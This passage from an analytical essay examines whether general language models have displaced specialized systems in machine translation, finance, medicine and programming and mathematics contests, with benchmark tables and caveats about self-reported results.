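Evidence from human evaluation in 2026 is still thin. Alconost, which sells translation services, reports in *Best LLM for Translation in 2026* that Gemini, Claude and GPT scored highest with its linguists and on its own quality index, while DeepL, Amazon, Microsoft and ModernMT came in the bottom half. It adds that this gap did not exist in 2023. The samples are small, with only 155 for Microsoft, and Alconost chose the texts itself, but the results point in the same direction as WMT's.

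### How Cohere made a translator from a general model

North Small Translate, a translation model from the Canadian company Cohere, is an example of a specialized system in late 2026. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026, *North Small Translate*) built it on the same foundation as Cohere's general model, Command A+. The translation model has 218 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the large Transformer of 2017, but uses only 25 billion of them for any one piece of text. The team trained it in five steps and evaluated its translations of the 2025 contest texts after each step.

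| Training step | Main purpose | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse supervised fine-tuning | Follow general instructions; extend coverage from 35 languages to 50 | 71.3 |
| Fine-grained supervised fine-tuning | Translate hard texts; correct and grade translations | 76.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | Prefer a corrected translation to the faulty draft | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Earn higher marks from a language model acting as judge | 80.0 |
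| Light preference optimization | Repair problems, some of which the previous step had caused | 81.8 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization instead gives it two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

After the first step, the model could already translate more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so training on randomly chosen texts would have improved it little. The team therefore kept mainly the documents on which an early version had failed. To produce the pairs for the third step, the model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors, and a third corrected them. The second and third models repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if no major error remained. Each pair consisted of the original draft as the worse answer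 and the corrected version as the better one.

The data used to train translation systems has changed greatly since 2019, when it was mainly parallel text by human translators. Cohere used such text only in the first step of training its specialized model, which was built on general training. Other models generated and scored much of the later training data.

Cohere then tested the model on the 2026 contest texts, which WMT released after the model was complete, with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge. North Small Translate scored 83.6 and Command A+ scored 76.5, even though only Command A+ could reason before answering. Because the two models share a foundation, this is unusually clean evidence that specialized training still improves translation. When North Small Translate also checked and corrected its own drafts, its score rose to 84.4.

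DeepL scored 81.4 in the same test and Google Translate 68.2. North Small Translate led overall but not in every language group. DeepL was slightly ahead of it on European languages, by 82.3 to 82.0, and Gemma 4, a general model from Google with only 31 billion parameters, beat it on Middle Eastern and Asian languages, by 88.4 to 86.1.

Cohere made these measurements itself, and the paper discloses that its lead author helps organize WMT. The results also depend on the test. On an easier set based on the 2024 contest, the older metric xCOMET gave North Small Translate 80.6, Google Translate 80.8, Command A+ 81.0 and DeepL 81.8, so both the specialist's lead and Google's deficit disappeared. Cohere has a reason to prefer the language model as judge. When its researchers compared both methods with human ratings of 24,000 passages, the language model chose the better of two translations 50.6%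 of the time, against 44.9% for xCOMET, in a test that also counts ties.

### Against the largest general models

Cohere compared its model only with commercial translators and with open models of under a trillion parameters. Alibaba and Tencent also tested their translators against leading closed models. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter translator that Alibaba made from its general model Qwen3. Tencent's Hy-MT3 has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time.

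| Specialist | Its score | General models in the same test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 of 100 | Mistral Large 3: 81.6; Qwen 3.5 397B: 81.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | 4.60 of 5 | GPT-5.5: 4.63; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 4.59 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Hy-MT3 | 88.5 of 100 | GPT-6.1-Sol: 92.1; Claude Opus 5.5: 91.8; Gemini 4 Argon: 89.9 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen 3.5 397B |

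Each developer measured its own model, so the scores cannot be compared across rows. Lumen may also have an unfair advantage within its own row, because the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is the model whose scores Alibaba used as the reward during training. Tower gained such an advantage in 2024 by optimizing for the metric that then ranked it.

Tencent's results look more credible because they include comparisons that Tencent lost. They may still be biased, because one of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also a contestant and came first with 94.1 when it could reason at length. When the judge was an open model from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 83.3, followed by GPT-6.1-Sol with 83.0 and Hy-MT3 with 81.9. The largest general models were ahead under both judges, though by less than two points under the second.

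Tencent's earlier claims are another reason for caution. In 2025, The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* reported that two 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan models scored about 4.7% above Gemini 2.5 Pro on benchmarks. In the WMT human evaluation later that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished first, well ahead of Tencent's entry.

A specialized model can still beat general ones on narrower work. Tencent and the developers of its game *Honor of Kings* had people judge translations of game text, where one damaged formatting tag can break the program. Hy-MT3 scored 89.6 overall, compared with 88.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88.6 for GPT-5.5. Hy-MT3 used the wrong game term in 0.08% of samples, compared with 0.54% for Gemini. The developers already use the model in production, through their localization software, but Tencent was again judging its own product.

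The clearest advantage of specialized models is that they need less computation. *Hy-MT3* estimates the operations per translation as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens generated. With 3 billion active parameters and 150 tokens, that is 0.9 trillion operations. General models translate better when they write out their reasoning first, but this usually takes several times as much computation, and sometimes more than ten times as much. The WMT26 entry by Wu and colleagues, which used only general models, is an extreme case. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight versions of a text, and Gemini then made 142 comparisons to pick the best one. This method may suit a contest or an important contract, but it would be poorly suited to translating web pages while people wait for them to load.

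Strong systems still make serious mistakes. Cohere asked people to check translations in nine widely used languages from a system that was better than Command A+ but worse than North Small Translate. The reviewers found at least one major error in 24% of passages from the 2026 contest. General models also have problems that dedicated systems rarely had, such as replying in the wrong language or copying the source text.

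### What Google Translate and DeepL run

Google has moved its translator toward language models in stages. In June 2024, it announced 110 new languages for Google Translate and credited its PaLM 2 large language model with helping the service learn closely related languages. In December 2025, it said it was bringing Gemini's translation abilities to the service, first in the United States and India, for text between English and nearly 20 other languages. That launch covered a small part of the well over 200 languages Google Translate supports, but it included heavily used ones such as Spanish, Hindi and Chinese.

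Google's documentation for business customers has also offered a choice between a neural machine translation model and a language model called "Translation LLM". "Google Translate" therefore refers to several systems. A low score under that name, such as Cohere's 68.2, may come from an older system and may not reflect the translations that app users receive.

DeepL announced in July 2024 that it was moving to its own language model, specialized for translation and editing, which it contrasted with general-purpose models trained on the public internet. It said the model drew on more than seven years of proprietary data and on tutoring by language experts. The announcement left unclear whether DeepL had adapted a general model or built a specialized one separately. In 2026, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere could not determine how DeepL's system worked because they could access it only through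 its public interface.

### Languages with little data

Ngo expected general models to win where task data are scarce, and translation is a good test because the supply of parallel text varies widely between languages. In 2019, before large language models took over, Google researchers trained one translation model on more than 25 billion sentence pairs covering 103 languages. Translation improved for languages with little data because the model could reuse what it had learned from others. It tended to get worse for languages with plenty of data unless the researchers enlarged the network. This decline is the negative transfer that LeCun and his co-authors warn about.

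Tencent's tests allow a comparison for 2026. The scores are out of 100.

| Languages | Microsoft Translator | iFlytek Translator | Hy-MT3 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with better-covered languages | 89.1 | 87.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| English with 64 languages with less data | 79.4 | 76.7 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Mandarin with Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese | 55.8 | 76.8 | 83.9 | 92.1 |

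GPT-6.1-Sol's lead over Microsoft grows from 6 points to 14 and then to 36. The second judge gave smaller gaps in the same order. Ngo's version of the forecast predicts this pattern. The comparison is not quite between old systems and new ones, because a commercial service may now run a language model itself. The result for iFlytek, a Chinese company, also shows that a translator can do much better on neglected languages if its developers care about them.

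Hy-MT2, the previous version of Tencent's model, did not cover those 64 languages and scored only 67.8 when translating between them and English. Tencent expanded coverage from 38 languages to 102 in Hy-MT3, which scored 92.7, about one point below GPT-6.1-Sol. General models covered these languages without special effort, but a small specialist derived from a general model could nearly catch up once someone made that effort.

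The evidence is weakest for the smallest languages. The 2026 contest includes Ligurian and Ladin, from parts of Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Europe. Tencent left all three out of its comparison. In Alibaba's test of Lumen, 97.7% of translations into German passed, against 76.8% for Ligurian and 71.7% for Northern Sámi. Even the lower figures may be too high, since a language model that barely knows a language is a poor judge of it. In Cohere's training, reinforcement learning made the model worse in a few low-resource languages because the judge could not grade them properly.

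Some hand-built translation systems are still in use. Apertium, a free program that uses dictionaries and grammar rules written by people, translates between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and from Northern Sámi into Norwegian. Wikipedia's translation tool offers it to editors for some language pairs. For a language with few speakers and little text online, a linguist can still write rules that models have too few examples to learn.

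### The verdict for translation

Machine translation systems are mainly descended specialists, meaning specialized systems built from general models. Cohere, Alibaba and Tencent all started with general language models and trained them further for translation, as most WMT participants have done since 2024. DeepL's system probably belongs in this group too, though it is unclear whether it started from a general model.

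General models already do some of the translation that once went to dedicated services, as when someone pastes a letter into a chatbot. Google's use of Gemini for translation is another example, unless Google fine-tuned the model first. Older, separate specialized systems remain in use, and hand-built systems still handle a few language pairs. There are no public figures for the share of words each kind of system translates.

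The evidence strongly supports the training premise. General models with no dedicated translation system behind them finished first in the human evaluations of 2024 and 2025, and the best specialized translation models are now built from general models. The evidence for the deployment premise is weaker, because small, fast models suit high-volume translation, and a company can make one that scores within a few points of the leaders. The strong form of the forecast, that nobody would make translation models any more, was false as of October 2026.

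The trend since 2019 still favors general models, which have gone from almost no role in commercial translation to being the foundation of most new systems. The remaining specialized systems depend on being cheaper and on handling glossaries and formatting more reliably, but neither advantage is secure. Gemma 4, a general model small enough to run cheaply, came within about four points of North Small Translate in Cohere's test.

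## Language models built for finance and medicine

Finance and medicine each have their own vocabulary, large archives of private text, and customers who will pay to avoid mistakes, so both seemed likely to support specialized language models. By the spring of 2023, Bloomberg had built a large model for finance and Google had built two for medicine. Later that year, researchers reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, beat them on most public tests. In medicine, it is again unclear whether general models do better, because two studies from June 2026 compared the same commercial tool with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

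### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg sells financial data and news, and its analysts have collected financial documents for four decades. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50 billion parameters that the company trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, including Wikipedia and large collections of web pages. Developers had trained most earlier specialized models only on text from their own field or adapted them from general models. Bloomberg's team wanted a model that led on financial tasks and still handled ordinary language well. Citing the record of earlier specialized models, they wrote that "general models cannot replace them".

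Little of the training text was exclusive to Bloomberg. Web pages the company selected for their financial content made up 42% of the total, while articles by its own staff made up 0.7%. A rival could have collected much of the same text, though sorting and cleaning it would have taken a lot of work.

The team compared BloombergGPT with the open general models GPT-NeoX, OPT and the much larger BLOOM (176 billion parameters). Four internal tests required the models to judge whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country, and BloombergGPT led by 25 to more than 60 points on three of them. It also led at identifying the companies in a text and giving their stock tickers, with an average F1 score of 64.8 against 58.8 for OPT and 45.4 for BLOOM. F1 is high only when a system finds most of the right items and reports few wrong ones. BLOOM did slightly better when the task was only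 to find the names of people, places and organizations, scoring 64.8 to BloombergGPT's 62.6.

*FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival open project, estimated that training BloombergGPT took 650,000 hours of processor time and cost $2.67 million. It warned that such a model becomes outdated quickly because markets change and retraining is expensive. Bloomberg's comparison of its model with three open models became outdated even faster, because GPT-4 came out in the same month as Bloomberg's paper and was far stronger than any of the three.

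### GPT-4 on the same financial tasks

In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan's AI research group, soon made the missing comparison. They tested GPT-4 on public financial tasks with at most 20 solved examples in the prompt, then compared its results with Bloomberg's published scores and with those of small models that other researchers had trained on each task. The scores below are F1 out of 100, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of correct answers.

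| Task | Test items | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 970 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company or topic | 223 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 2,114 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 98 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named entities are related | 4,300 | Not tested | 46.9 | 56.3 |
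| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 421 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names. Its financial training probably contributed little to that win, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61.0 on the same task. The test was also small.

The comparison left out the tasks that mattered most to Bloomberg. The company kept both the model and its internal tests private, so Li and colleagues could not run GPT-4 on the sentiment and ticker tests where BloombergGPT had its largest leads. They also could not test GPT-4 on turning a plain request such as "Tesla price" into Bloomberg's own query language, a use the company had demonstrated. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have won because it was larger, so the result does not show that financial text was useless for training. A GPT-4-sized model with Bloomberg's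 data might have done better still.

In the last column of the table, a small model trained to sort headlines beat GPT-4 by 9 points, and one trained to find names beat it by 26. The name-finding model used a conditional random field, a statistical labeling method much older than large language models, and was trained on financial agreements like those in the test. When the same method was trained on ordinary news, its score fell to 17.2. GPT-4 did best where the answer required several steps of reasoning and arithmetic. BloombergGPT therefore lost to a stronger general model on reasoning and to smaller specialized models on fixed labeling tasks.

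### Med-PaLM and Medprompt

In medicine, Google instead adapted its general models. It built Med-PaLM by tuning a version of PaLM with 540 billion parameters on examples prepared by five clinicians, and Med-PaLM 2 by further training the newer PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, given five solved examples, answered 81.4% correctly. Across nine medical tests, Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4 on seven, tied on one and trailed by 0.1 percentage points on the other.

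Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then asked how much better GPT-4 would do with better prompts and no further training. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called their method Medprompt. It has three parts:

1. GPT-4 works through a set of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps only the examples in which GPT-4 reached the right answer.
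2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt along with the reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, so GPT-4 made 27% fewer mistakes. GPT-4 with Medprompt matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine tests, though one of the wins was by a single question out of 500. It also used far fewer model calls than Med-PaLM 2, which needed as many as 44 for one question.

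One part of the study is close to Sutton's original argument, because computation replaced expert labor and improved the result. When Nori and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with worked examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, it scored 83.8% on MedQA. With examples that GPT-4 had written itself, it scored 86.9%.

Describing Medprompt as "prompting alone" is slightly generous, because it drew its practice questions and answers from the benchmarks' own training sets. GPT-4 therefore used much the same kind of task data as a tuned model, but received it in the prompt rather than through fine-tuning. The team held back a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 scored just as well on them, so the team had probably not fitted the method to the test. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions during its original training, and they warned that exam scores do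 not show how well a system would work in a clinic.

### Small models on fixed tasks

Exams test broad knowledge and reasoning, but much of the work in hospitals and banks is narrower, such as finding every disease name in patient or client records. On this kind of task, small specialized models kept a clear lead for longer than they did on exams. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical notes, substantially outperformed prompted general models, even when few labeled examples were available. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that, at finding disease names, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 71.3, compared with 90.0 for the best earlier system.

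Bloomberg's researchers gave a good explanation of why general models struggle to label names in text. In a headline that begins "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter", one client may want "Mr. Musk" labeled as the name and another only "Musk". One may count Twitter as an organization and another as a product. A model trained on thousands of labeled examples learns the client's conventions. A prompted model has to guess them from a few examples, and a more intelligent model would still have to guess. Prompts can now include long labeling instructions, which should narrow the gap, but somebody has to write them.

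A model with 345 million parameters needs less than a hundredth of the computation per token that BloombergGPT needed. For a hospital with millions of old records to search, that could be reason enough to choose the smaller model. However, a model trained on a hospital's own notes may leak patients' details, so the hospital should check it before releasing it.

In these results from 2023 and 2024, small trained models led general models by 9 to 26 points in accuracy on several labeling tasks. General models have improved enormously since GPT-4, so we can't tell from these results how much of that lead remains in late 2026. The small models' cost advantage is more likely to have survived, since it comes from their size.

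### Whether medical training still helps

The fairest way to measure the value of specialized training is to compare a tuned model with its base model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) did this for several models and found that medical training improved MedGemma-4B's scores by about 17% and BioMed-R1-8B's by about 20%. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average in the same comparison. The gain from switching to a newer general model can be larger than the gain from medical tuning.

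*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found the same two effects on a larger scale. It tested 61 models, including six medical ones, on 30 sets of medical tasks. The medical models beat their general counterparts on nearly everything. But on tasks with checkable answers, general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic took the top five places, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3 came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 and well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage on the open-ended tasks because one of the judges was a smaller OpenAI model.

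*BRIDGE* (2025) compared 95 models on text from real clinical practice and found that medical models as a group did no better than general ones. The best medical model, MedGemma-27B, came 14th, though it finished ahead of several larger general models.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most of the questions require reading an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope picture. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. These averages alone don't show that scientific training lowers a model's score by 12 points.

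The averages do not support that conclusion, because the specialists did not start from the same models as the general group. The four specialists averaged 25.0 after their scientific training, but the test did not measure what they would have averaged without it. The training would have raised their average by 5 points if it had started at 20, and lowered it by 5 points if it had started at 30. The gap between the two groups is 12.3 points in both cases. Han and colleagues say that their comparison does not separate specialization from size, training or settings.

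The specialist group is also narrow. All four models belong to one family, called Intern, because few scientific models can handle the images in the test. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that one of them has a trillion parameters. Its developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory call it a "Specializable Generalist", so it is only partly a specialist. The general group included the newest models from the richest laboratories and some from Alibaba, where most of the test's creators work.

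Top scores matter more than averages to someone choosing a model today. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%, while Intern-S2 Preview-397B, which Han and colleagues singled out as an improvement on earlier scientific models, scored 29.0%. Whatever the cause, general models have a large practical advantage on this kind of question.

### OpenEvidence against general models

Doctors mostly encounter specialized AI through commercial services such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions for professionals. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports on a dispute over whether these services are better than general models.

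The dispute began with a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, submitted in December 2025 and published in June 2026. The published version compared the two services with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Three AI models judged the answers to 500 questions from two public benchmarks, and the general models did better. Peer reviewers objected that the answers might have been in the general models' training data. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and 12 physicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general models again did better.

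OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest. It said the team had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the test, since the team had published only some of the real questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, thought the physicians' ratings would favor general models because those models write more fluently.

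Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written which answer. The "win difference" is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

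| System | Win difference for accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources, although the general models could search the web too. These results call for caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part, though Feng and colleagues do not work for the company and fixed their analysis in advance. Only 1.2% of the physicians completed the survey, and about half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, and its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1 on questions from a public benchmark. GPT-5.5 may have done badly partly because it wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and the physicians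 tended to prefer longer ones.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the better answers came from the kind of system doctors had originally asked. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a medical education center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many doctors do this, both studies could be right about the questions they tested.

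Neither study measured whether patients did better.

### What hospitals and banks use

Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their work, and that OpenEvidence estimates 40% use its product. Doctors across the United States send it more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues. Many hospitals are also introducing assistants built on general models, which vendors advertise as compliant with US health privacy law. Both general and specialized systems are therefore in use, often by the same doctor.

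Large banks have adopted general models for work with documents. In 2023, Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant that uses GPT-4 to answer questions using the bank's research. In 2024, JPMorgan Chase introduced LLM Suite, an internal service that gives employees access to general models from outside companies. Banks detect fraud and score loans with different models, which work on tables of numbers rather than documents.

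### The verdict for finance and medicine

In finance, general models have taken over much of the open-ended text work, such as answering questions about reports. BloombergGPT was a separate specialist, since Bloomberg trained it from scratch, although half of its training text was general. It is the clearest case so far of an expensive specialist that a general model overtook almost immediately, at least on public tasks. For fixed labeling tasks, the most recent good evidence favored small models trained for the task. Most of these were descended specialists, fine-tuned from general language models such as BERT.

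General models now handle some medical tasks, while specialized models handle others. MedGemma, like Med-PaLM before it, is a specialized model built from a general one. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature, which leaves open whether its developers also started from a general model.

Evidence from both fields largely supports the training premise, because general training produced the strongest models on most tests and gave medical developers their best starting point. The strong form of the forecast fails, since companies still make medical models and a large share of American doctors use OpenEvidence, a specialized service. But Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customization for its users, which may not require a separate model. If a hospital could get the same results by giving a general model better sources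 and instructions, OpenEvidence would have the kind of advantage Petersson described in 2025, one that lasts only until general models no longer need the extra engineering.

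## Programming and mathematics contests

General models have overtaken specialized systems most clearly in contests. In 2024, the leading AI entries in programming and mathematics were systems made or adapted for the purpose. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal scores in both fields. By October 2026, two of them had solved every problem from the last three international programming olympiads. However, the software that checks answers has changed little, and some companies still make models only for coding.

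### The procedure behind o1-ioi

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for high-school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, split into subtasks that earn partial credit. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask.

DeepMind's AlphaCode set the pattern for contest systems in 2022. It generated up to a million programs per problem, then used a selection procedure that its engineers had designed to pick ten to submit. OpenAI took a similar approach at the 2024 IOI, which it described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The team started from o1, a general language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems produced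 o1-ioi. The team then added a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

1. People split each problem into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote small programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The software kept an input if at least 75% of the checks accepted it, until it had 256.
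3. It ran every program on those inputs and grouped together the programs whose outputs all matched. Correct programs should agree with one another, while wrong ones often fail in different ways.
4. It scored each program with a learned function and deducted points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public tests. A group's score was the average of its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. The team tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads.
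5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. After solving a subtask, it discarded programs for larger subtasks that disagreed with the solution.

OpenAI later ran its next reasoning model, o3, on the same six problems without this procedure. o3 received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it. The team submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had used the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

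| System | Submissions per problem | How the programs were chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation used | 395.64 |

The selection procedure gained 57 points over random choice. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose by another 149 points, which shows that o1-ioi had often written good programs that the procedure did not select.

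### Sutton's pattern within a year

Few cases fit Sutton's account so closely. Engineers put their knowledge of the contest into a program, which improved results at once, but o3, a model with more training, then did better without that program. o3 had also learned to do part of what the engineers had designed. When it could not easily verify a solution, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two programs.

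Several things besides the procedure changed between o1-ioi and o3, so the 183-point difference in their scores does not measure the effect of removing it. o3 had gone through more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI tested a version with newer training data. o1-ioi competed live, while OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, although it checked that the problems were not in the training data. El-Kishky and colleagues did not report a test of o3 with the old procedure, which might have raised its score further. The result shows that a model could win gold without the procedure, but leaves open whether the procedure had become useless.

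Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, show some of these effects separately. o1 had a rating of 1673, and the extra training on code raised it to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests added 285 points, bringing the rating to 2092. The more elaborate grouping and ranking in the full procedure added another 122, bringing it to 2214. o3 reached 2724.

### Nvidia's system at the 2026 olympiad

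Researchers still used hand-designed procedures after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped and ranked candidate solutions from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's downloadable general model, to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. In later tests at Nvidia, the same model earned 40.7% of the points from a single attempt, or about 244 out of 600, below the 438.3 required for gold.

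The same group then built a more specialized system. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Nvidia's general Nemotron models on solutions that other models had written. They also designed a five-round procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the software submits ten that differ from one another, then adds their scores and some of the earlier programs to the next prompt. GenCorrect raised the larger model's score on the 2025 problems from 304 for a single attempt to 502.

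Nvidia ran its system during the IOI in August 2026 on up to 760 of its own processors, with the same time limits as the students and no internet access. It scored 535.4, while the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). For the live run, the team enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs and added a selection step with generated tests, much like OpenAI's in 2024. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so these changes may have made no difference.

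Fine-tuning improved Nvidia's model but did not put it ahead of the best general models. The live system learned from solutions by GLM-5.2, a general model. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and Nvidia's model scored 59.4% at full precision. The team lowered the model's numerical precision to make it run 3.7 times as fast, which reduced its score to 52.8%. The live system's victory over the students therefore depended heavily on repeated attempts and feedback.

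General models have since done better with less help. The *IOI* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent testing company, gives each model one attempt at the problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026 inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models can run their own tests, but they have no internet access and get no feedback on their scores until they finish. As of the 12 October 2026 update, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had solved all 18 problems, at an average cost of $5.31 and $6.50 per problem respectively. GPT-5.6 Terra had also scored 100% on the 2026 problems.

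The average score across models fell from 60.8% on the 2024 set to 52.9% on the 2026 set, possibly because some of the older problems were in the models' training data. Such exposure can't easily explain the perfect scores on the 2026 set, because Vals AI reports that the contest took place after the training cutoffs of Astra and Terra. Hand-designed selection still helps weaker models, but the strongest general models can now solve olympiad problems without it.

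### Mathematics moves from formal proof to ordinary language

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combined a language model with a hand-built engine that derives facts about a figure from fixed rules. When the engine ran out of deductions, the language model proposed a new point or line to draw, and the engine tried again. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It improved through reinforcement learning, with the results of Lean's proof checks as the reward.

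AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some problems, while students have nine hours for all six.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, according to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language first. The programmer Simon Willison noted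 that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Neither used outside tools, such as a proof checker.

Google had still prepared Gemini for the task by giving it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching IMO questions. AlphaProof was itself built on learning and search, so its replacement by general models a year later supports the forecast more than it supports Sutton's original lesson.

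Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in 2026, Huawei for its Celia system and Xiaohongshu for dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42 out of 42. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) points out that the companies did not publish enough detail to compare the size of the models, the computation they used or the number of attempts. Their scores are weaker evidence about general models than the 2025 results, because the amount of specialized training and software the two companies used is unknown.

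### Which scores the organizers confirmed

The organizers confirmed some contest results, while others depend on what the companies reported.

| Contest | System | Result | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators graded it |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 | OpenAI; former medalists graded it |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI's general models | Sixth against 330 students | OpenAI |
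| ICPC 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | The contest's director confirmed a gold-level result |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI's general models | 12 of 12 problems | OpenAI, which says an official judge scored it |
| AtCoder finals 2026 | OpenAI's model | First in both divisions | The organizers, at an event OpenAI sponsored |
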